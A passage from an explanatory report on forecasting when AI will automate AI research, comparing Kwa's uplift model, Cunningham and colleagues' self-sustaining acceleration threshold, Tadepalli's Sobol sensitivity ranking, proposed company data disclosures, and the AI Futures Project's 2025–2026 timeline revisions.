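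The true f could be almost anywhere between 26 percent, which would give an uplift of 1.35x, and 90 percent, which would give 10x. The 26 percent figure excludes the level below, where AI also does much of the work, and people still spend time supervising the work that AI leads. The index therefore shows a rapid change in how people at Anthropic work, but it doesn't measure how much faster they work. Anthropic also acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

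### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa built his model for METR around f, using two equations:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} A^{1-\beta} \qquad\qquad f = \frac{1}{1+(CA/E_{50})^{-v}}$$

A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of human researchers and C is compute, so CA is effective compute. The first equation is the Jones equation with labor and compute as separate inputs and labor multiplied by the uplift 1/(1 − f), where f is the automated share of the work. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labor and compute help. The second equation is Kwa's S-shaped curve for f. $E_{50}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and v is the steepness of the curve.

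Kwa's range for f in January 2026 is 25 to 50 percent, which corresponds to a labor uplift of 1.33x to 2x. He assumed human labor would double every year until 2029 and then grow 10 percent a year. The median date for 99 percent automation is late 2032 in his introduction and mid-2032 in his list of results. He wrote the piece in about 15 hours and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. In most runs, algorithms also become at least a thousand times more efficient by 2035, and research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold.

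To be cautious, he assumed that AI never automates all of the work, that one kind of task can't substitute for another, and that the automated share doesn't rise faster than the S-curve allows. He also left out superhuman research taste.

In his sensitivity analysis, Kwa fixed one parameter at a time and let the others vary. When he set β, which controls how quickly ideas get harder to find, to 0.9 (near the top of his range), the median date was 2034. A shallow S-curve alone pushed the median to 2036 only if raising f from 50 to 73 percent took more than a 37-fold increase in effective compute. He therefore thinks a date after 2036 requires both a high β and a shallow curve, unless AI progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

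In a rough calculation, present uplift matters less than the steepness of the curve. The calculation assumes that effective compute keeps growing thirteenfold a year. With steepness in the middle of Kwa's range, f takes 6.3 years to reach 99 percent if it starts at 25 percent and 5.1 years if it starts at 50 percent, so the entire disagreement about present uplift changes the result by only a little over a year. If f starts at 37.5 percent, it takes 3 years on the steepest curve in his range and 8.4 years on the shallowest. Even a very good uplift study can't measure steepness by itself, because that requires at least two studies done at different times.

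### Whether uplift gives a narrower forecast

Kwa expected even rough estimates of uplift to give much tighter intervals than time horizons do. Lifland thought uplift estimates might do only as well or slightly better, because he saw so little evidence about present uplift. He also thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability that 99 percent automation would arrive before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's forecast.

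Kwa replied that a model has to fit the past as well as the present. If AI gave little uplift before 2025 and a lot by 2026, the curve must be steep, which already counts against dates in the late 2040s. He used this reasoning to support a 14-year horizon, against Lifland's 125 years. He was unsure whether later tasks would be as easy to automate as the early ones. He and Lifland agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better basis by the end of 2026.

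Kwa's curve and the AI Futures Project's simple model turn out to make the same assumption. If u is the labor uplift, then

$$u - 1 = \frac{1}{1-f} - 1 = \frac{f}{1-f}$$

On Kwa's S-curve, f/(1 − f) grows exponentially when effective compute does, so the gain u − 1 has a constant doubling time, which makes the evidence easy to compare. The table shows how long uplift would take to rise from 2x to 20x (95 percent automation) and to 100x (99 percent).

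| Basis | Doubling time of the gain | 2x to 20x | 2x to 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff surveys, from 1.25x to 4x in seven months | 2 months | 8 months | 13 months |
| The same, adjusted because Mythos was above the trend | 3.5 months | 15 months | 23 months |
| Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | 21 months | 33 months |
| METR's survey, March 2025 to March 2026 | 7 months | 29 months | 46 months |
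| Kwa's model, middle of the range, initial growth rate | 9 months | 39 months | 61 months |
| METR's survey, respondents' forecast to March 2027 | 21 months | 87 months | 136 months |

The first three rows are about coding and the others are about work more broadly, so they aren't fully comparable. Still, the estimates for 99 percent automation range from one to eleven years away, which supports Lifland's doubt more than Kwa's hope.

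One advantage of uplift is that its doubling time comes out right even if people always report twice the gain they really get. The forecast is then off by only one doubling. Kokotajlo relies on this when he uses Anthropic's surveys, even though he suspects the staff overestimate their gains. The argument fails if the exaggeration grows over time, for instance because employees get more excited about each new model.

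### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues derived their threshold, a 15 percent gain in research productivity per index point, from a condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

$$r \times s \times q > 1$$

Here r is the returns to research, and s is how many points an AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.72 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). Each additional point increases research effort by the proportion q.

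They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research input had both grown about threefold a year. They estimated s at 6.5 by comparing models' scores with their training compute, assuming that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equal gain in compute does. So q has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points, and with r at 1, those seven points have to triple research effort to keep the pace from falling. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

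To estimate the actual value of q, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave no uplift then and used the 4x from Anthropic's poll as the uplift now. A 4x uplift spread evenly over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 9 percent per point.

They think 4x is very likely too high, and argue that even 4x falls short of the threshold. If we use METR's figure of 2x instead, q is only 4 percent. It falls further if we account for labor being only part of research effort. On these grounds, their conclusion looks well supported.

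The threshold is much less certain because it depends on r. If r were 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the threshold would be 8 percent, and 9 percent would be enough. If r were 0.73, as it would be on Tadepalli's figures if AI had increased research input by 50 percent in a year, the threshold would be 21 percent. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had produced no gain and the last eight the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have been worth 17 percent. Cunningham and colleagues see signs of such a rise, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

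Cunningham and colleagues also give a second way to estimate q that doesn't require asking anyone about productivity. The method multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by the value of one extra index point, measured as an equivalent increase in the number of AI researchers. Older studies suggest that one point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. If the figure is 30 percent, a company would have to spend more than half of its research budget on running AI for q to pass the 15 percent threshold. If it is 15 percent, q would not pass even if the company spent the whole budget on running AI. But those studies used earlier models, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the spending share.

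### What uplift leaves open about full automation

Present uplift mostly reflects the tasks that are easiest for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that benchmarks leave out two features of real research: researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and they wait a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm helped. If most of the remaining tasks have these features, f could rise quickly to 80 or 90 percent and then stall, and nobody could predict this from the uplift measured before the stall.

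The models treat the last tasks differently, and existing data can't show which is right. Kwa's f never reaches 100 percent, but in the AI Futures Model the curve for coding levels off at 105 percent by default, so AI reaches full automation at a finite level of capability. Kwa finds the 105 somewhat arbitrary. If the two curves are otherwise the same, f is 37.5 percent on Kwa's curve when it is 39.4 percent on the other, and the formula gives uplifts of 1.6x and 1.65x. No existing study could detect that difference. But when Kwa's curve reaches 95.2 percent, with people still doing one task in 21, the other curve has already reached full automation.

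*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that new evidence may neither reveal an intelligence explosion in advance nor rule one out. Trials that compare work with and without AI are the most rigorous source of evidence, but they will become harder to run as AI improves, because METR has to pay people to work without it. At 50 percent automation, the group without AI needs two hours to match each hour the other group works, and at 99 percent it needs a hundred.

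## Which measurements would narrow forecasts, and what has moved them so far

Good studies of AI research are slow and expensive, so researchers have to choose what to measure first. A parameter is most worth measuring if the forecast depends heavily on it and forecasters are still very unsure of its value. Tadepalli ranked his model's inputs this way for the question of whether AI progress turns into a software intelligence explosion.

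### The Sobol index

He used the first-order Sobol index, which takes its name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol. It is the share of an outcome's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the exact value of one input and nothing else:

$$S_i = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left(\operatorname{Var}[Y \mid x_i]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

Here Y is 1 if a simulation run produces an explosion and 0 if it doesn't. Var[Y | $x_i$] is the variance of Y among runs with the same value of the input $x_i$, and E averages that variance over the input's possible values.

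In Tadepalli's simulation, 49 percent of runs produce an explosion, so the variance of Y is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. In the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth, no run produces an explosion, so no variance remains. In the fastest fifth, 85 percent do, which leaves a variance of 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13. Averaged over all runs, learning how fast efficiency grows removes 45 percent of the variance.

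| Input | Share of variance removed | As unsure as someone who gives a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 45% | 84% or 16% |
| Growth of research input | 11% | 67% or 33% |
| How quickly longer tasks become rarer (k) | 2% | 57% or 43% |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 2% | 57% or 43% |
| Software's share of time horizon growth | 1% | 55% or 45% |
| Growth of the time horizon | 0% | Almost unchanged |
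| Everything except the growth of efficiency | 24% | 75% or 25% |

The individual shares add up to 61 percent, because some of the variance disappears only when a forecaster learns several inputs together. An explosion requires efficiency to grow faster than research input, so knowing one of these rates helps much more if you also know the other. Counting researchers would therefore remove more than 11 percent of the variance for a forecaster who already has a good figure for efficiency.

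The index also assumes perfect knowledge, so it is an upper limit on what a real study of one input could contribute.

### How the ranking depends on the model

Tadepalli's ranking depends on the ranges he chose. His range for research input is 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold growth a year, and with that range research input accounts for only about 15 percent of the variance in efficiency returns, measured on a log scale. If he widened the range to include 23 percent a year, the growth rate of research staff across the whole sector, research input would account for about 60 percent and would matter more than efficiency. His range for efficiency could also be wider, since it starts at 0.42 log points a year and one of his four sources gives 0.09.

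The model also leaves out compute for experiments. The elasticity in the table describes how well one research task can replace another, so it doesn't directly measure whether labor can replace experiments. It affects only the capability returns, which are above 1 in most runs anyway, so learning its value rarely changes the result.

If a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that a shortage of experiment compute would prevent any explosion, whatever the six inputs turn out to be, the probability of an explosion falls to about 25 percent. Learning whether the shortage would prevent an explosion then removes 32 percent of the variance, while learning the growth of efficiency removes only 15 percent. The question about the shortage ranks first in this example, but it isn't in Tadepalli's table.

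Time horizons are at the bottom of his table, but they are among the most important measurements for anyone who wants a date from the AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo and Kwa both found that changing only the shape of the horizon curve can move the forecast date of the Automated Coder by years. The rankings differ because they concern different outcomes. The growth of the time horizon can determine when AI takes over coding but have little influence on whether progress sustains itself afterwards.

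Changing one input at a time, as Kokotajlo did, shows how far the date can move but not how likely the new value is. It can also miss correlations between inputs. In the AI Futures Model, parameter values that make coding ability improve quickly tend to occur with values that make research taste improve quickly. AI Futures Project found that in 17 percent of all runs, taste improves so fast that each doubling of research uplift takes less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The share is 35 percent among runs with a superhuman coder in 2027. A superhuman coder in 2027 would therefore roughly double the model's probability of a very fast takeoff.

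But the authors assumed this connection, and Kokotajlo isn't sure it is right. He suspects a late arrival could also lead to an extremely fast takeoff, because so much compute would have accumulated by then.

### Data that AI companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the data they want from AI companies and match each item to a parameter. They compare costs only for the experiments on labor and compute and don't discuss why companies might refuse. The costs and motives below are inferences from what each request would involve.

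| Data | What it would inform | Likely cost | Why a company might withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including post-training | Growth of algorithmic efficiency, and so r | Very low, since companies have the figures | Rivals could work out how efficient its methods are |
| Staff by role and seniority | Growth of research input, and so r | Low | It would help rivals recruit |
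| Spending on experiments, by area and year | Growth of research input, and how far compute limits research | Some accounting work | It would show which research directions the company is betting on |
| Spending on running AI for research | Growth of research input, and the gain in research effort per index point (q) | Some accounting work | It would show how far the company has automated its own research |
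| Total research spending, with a suitable price index | A second estimate of the growth of research input | Moderate, since no existing index fits | Investors and rivals could use the figures |
| Results from teams with random amounts of labor and compute | Elasticity of substitution (σ) | High | Rivals would learn how best to divide their own budgets |
| Randomized trial of the gain from extra AI capability | q | Moderate, since some staff would have to use a weaker model | A small gain would hurt sales, and a large one might alarm regulators |
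| Performance of AI, people and mixed teams on real training problems | How research effort rises with AI capability | High in compute and expert time | The problems and their solutions are trade secrets |
| Efficiency gains measured at several scales | Whether better algorithms raise capability as much as extra compute does | Very high at frontier scale | It would reveal which methods work in large models |
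| Spending on training data | The contribution of data, separate from compute | Low | It would reveal suppliers and training priorities |
| Interviews with research staff | Which research tasks AI still does badly | Low | Staff might disclose unreleased work |

The measurements in the first two rows are probably the best value, because they cost almost nothing and bear on the two growth rates that determine r. Companies could also protect some secrets by publishing growth rates without absolute amounts, since r depends only on the growth rates and on how spending divides between inputs.

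However, companies do have to publish how they divide their research spending. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding grew 100-fold, but this is hard to use because the company didn't give the share itself. If this kind of input kept growing 100-fold every six months, Cunningham and colleagues' r of 1 would fall to 0.93 on their formula with the input at 1 percent of research spending, and to 0.58 with it at 10 percent. OpenAI's figure is compatible with either share.

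The trial of extra capability would give everyone a model but give some people a better one, which avoids the problem that people no longer want to work without AI. The effect of a one-point difference on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be hard to detect, since even at the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration it raises research effort by only about 15 percent. With models eight points apart, the same threshold corresponds to a 3.4-fold gain, which a modest trial could detect or rule out. The result would be an average over all eight points, so the trial could miss a recent rise in the gain per point.

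METR has already published a small test of what a company gets for its spending on AI researchers. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Interviews with contributors suggested that human labor costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement. Agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress mostly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The curve relating agents' progress to spending comes from a single run on one problem that many people had already worked on. A company could repeat the test on several of its own training problems, where more easy improvements may remain.

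Outsiders can do some of this work without permission. One estimate of q depends on how many extra AI researchers one index point is worth. The existing figure combines two studies that used different tasks and model generations, so one new study on public benchmarks could improve it. Revenue figures from data suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI would also give a partial estimate of spending on training data.

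The input that ranks first for Tadepalli is how quickly the compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance is falling. None of the requests directly covers it. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead for the compute used to train models. A company could measure the decline by running its old and new models on the same tasks and chips. This would be cheap, but it would reveal the company's running costs, and so its profit margins.

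### The five-year shift of December 2025

Better data would narrow forecasts only if forecasters respond to data, and the largest recent revision had little to do with new measurements. With a faster-than-exponential time horizon curve, the model behind *AI 2027* put the superhuman coder in January 2027. Its successor put the same milestone in December 2031, which is five years later, or a little over three years later than the old model's exponential version. AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference, using Lifland's median parameters:

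| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder | About 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Compute for experiments included as an input | About 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of this clearly comes from a new measurement, the finding that the 80 percent time horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland's earlier parameters predicted. That figure is one-sided because it leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50 percent. The lower projections for compute and staff may also reflect some new data, but they are guesses about the future.

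The largest item is the correction of mistakes in the old model, which left out diminishing returns to research. If AI made researchers twice as productive and stayed at that level, algorithmic efficiency in the model would grow twice as fast forever. In the Jones equation, growth speeds up and then falls back as ideas get harder to find. The old model's authors hadn't realized they were assuming a permanent speedup.

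The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder. Its authors attribute half of the overestimate to a bug and half to an optimistic choice of curve. A careful reader of the model could have noticed in April 2025, without any new data about AI, that it left out diminishing returns.

Lifland had partly allowed for such mistakes. With his parameters, the old model's overall median, which accounts for uncertainty in its inputs, was December 2028, but he pushed his own median to 2030 because of unknown problems with the model. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. His forecast therefore moved less than the model's did. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news articles about the new model contained substantial errors. To reduce confusion, they also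 changed the model's public website to show Kokotajlo's parameters by default instead of Lifland's.

### What Kokotajlo said would change his mind

When the new model came out, Kokotajlo listed the evidence he would watch for. Such a list makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result later.

He would forecast earlier dates if time horizons and other benchmarks kept improving at the current pace or faster. Revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would also point to earlier dates, and twofold or less to later ones. He wanted to know how much AI models' performance improves when they have more time for a task, and how far that still falls short of people. The answer could move his forecast a long way in either direction. If he got a reliable trend in coding uplift, he would at least refit the model to it, and might rebuild it around that trend.

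He also had private information that pointed to somewhat earlier dates. He kept his median unchanged but expected to move it earlier within one to three months. This is odd, because a forecaster who expects to move in one direction usually has reason to move at once. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the later revision came from information they never saw.

### The revisions of 2026

That revision came on 2 April, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. The change came partly from new measurements and partly from new judgments. In January, METR's enlarged task suite had shown faster recent growth, and Kokotajlo had since reduced his horizon requirement to one year. On the simplified growth curves used earlier, that reduction alone accounts for up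 to a third of the change.

Sometimes a forecast moves without any new information. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also appeared, first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. They then moved to slightly later dates, mainly because they had thought more carefully, and said their views weren't very stable.

The August update moved the dates only slightly earlier, but AI Futures Project was somewhat more confident in them. Its new methods based on coding uplift and revenue followed Kokotajlo's list, and the authors gave uplift the most weight.

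Kokotajlo had hoped for a reliable trend in uplift, but the evidence still did not provide one. He chose a longer doubling time than Anthropic's staff surveys implied, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose subjective sense was that growth was slower. The evidence on revenue was clearer. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, well above Kokotajlo's fourfold mark, though the authors expected growth to slow and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold.

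One new measurement brought two forecasters closer together. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research's evaluation of AI research taste, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks where the answer can be checked. In response, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. Kokotajlo left his estimate unchanged because it was already 3, so the gap between them narrowed from 0.9 to 0.7.

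Kokotajlo also compared real events with the *AI 2027* scenario. Progress had been about 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario, depending on which measures the authors counted and how they combined them. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent, in early 2028. He moved his forecast one month earlier than the model's because of this comparison. The comparison is a useful check because he wrote the scenario before the events, but the authors had to estimate some of the comparisons. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the start of the scenario, which made progress on that measure look slower.

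Other changes in August were again corrections or judgments. One correction removed the assumption that people were producing today's pace of progress without AI. As AI contributed more, that assumption would have made the forecast too early. With Brendan Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Halstead, who was publishing his own forecasts for the first time, thought this was too confident and lowered the chances to 60 and 80 percent.

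The AI Futures Project's blog listed no further timelines update by 24 November. That month, Mother Jones reported a prediction by Kokotajlo for 2027. His forecast may have moved again, or the magazine may have described his existing views loosely, and the group had already objected in January to press accounts of its forecasts.

### Disputes over how to model takeoff

Kokotajlo expected little new evidence during 2026 about the period after AI automates coding. He thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at this stage than evidence about parameter values, though he still wanted better estimates of the important parameters.

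The change from the *AI 2027* takeoff model to its successor supports him. In the old model, each doubling of research uplift took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 20 percent longer than the last if only research taste improves, and doublings get faster in only 38 percent of runs. AI Futures Project attributes the lower chance of a fast takeoff mainly to its new framework. The old model based the returns to research on a guess about how long people alone would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. The new one combines three estimates: how much more the best researchers get from an experiment than typical researchers do, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

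The choice of framework also determines which measurements seem worth making. Tadepalli, whose model counts better taste as a gain in efficiency, would measure efficiency first. In the AI Futures Project's model, improving taste would drive an explosion, so a test like P-Zero Research's matters more. Neither measurement alone would show which model is right.

In August the AI Futures Project changed its takeoff model again, without new data. While working on AI policy proposals, the group added the training run that a company needs before it can benefit from a software improvement. This made very fast takeoffs less likely under both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's parameters.
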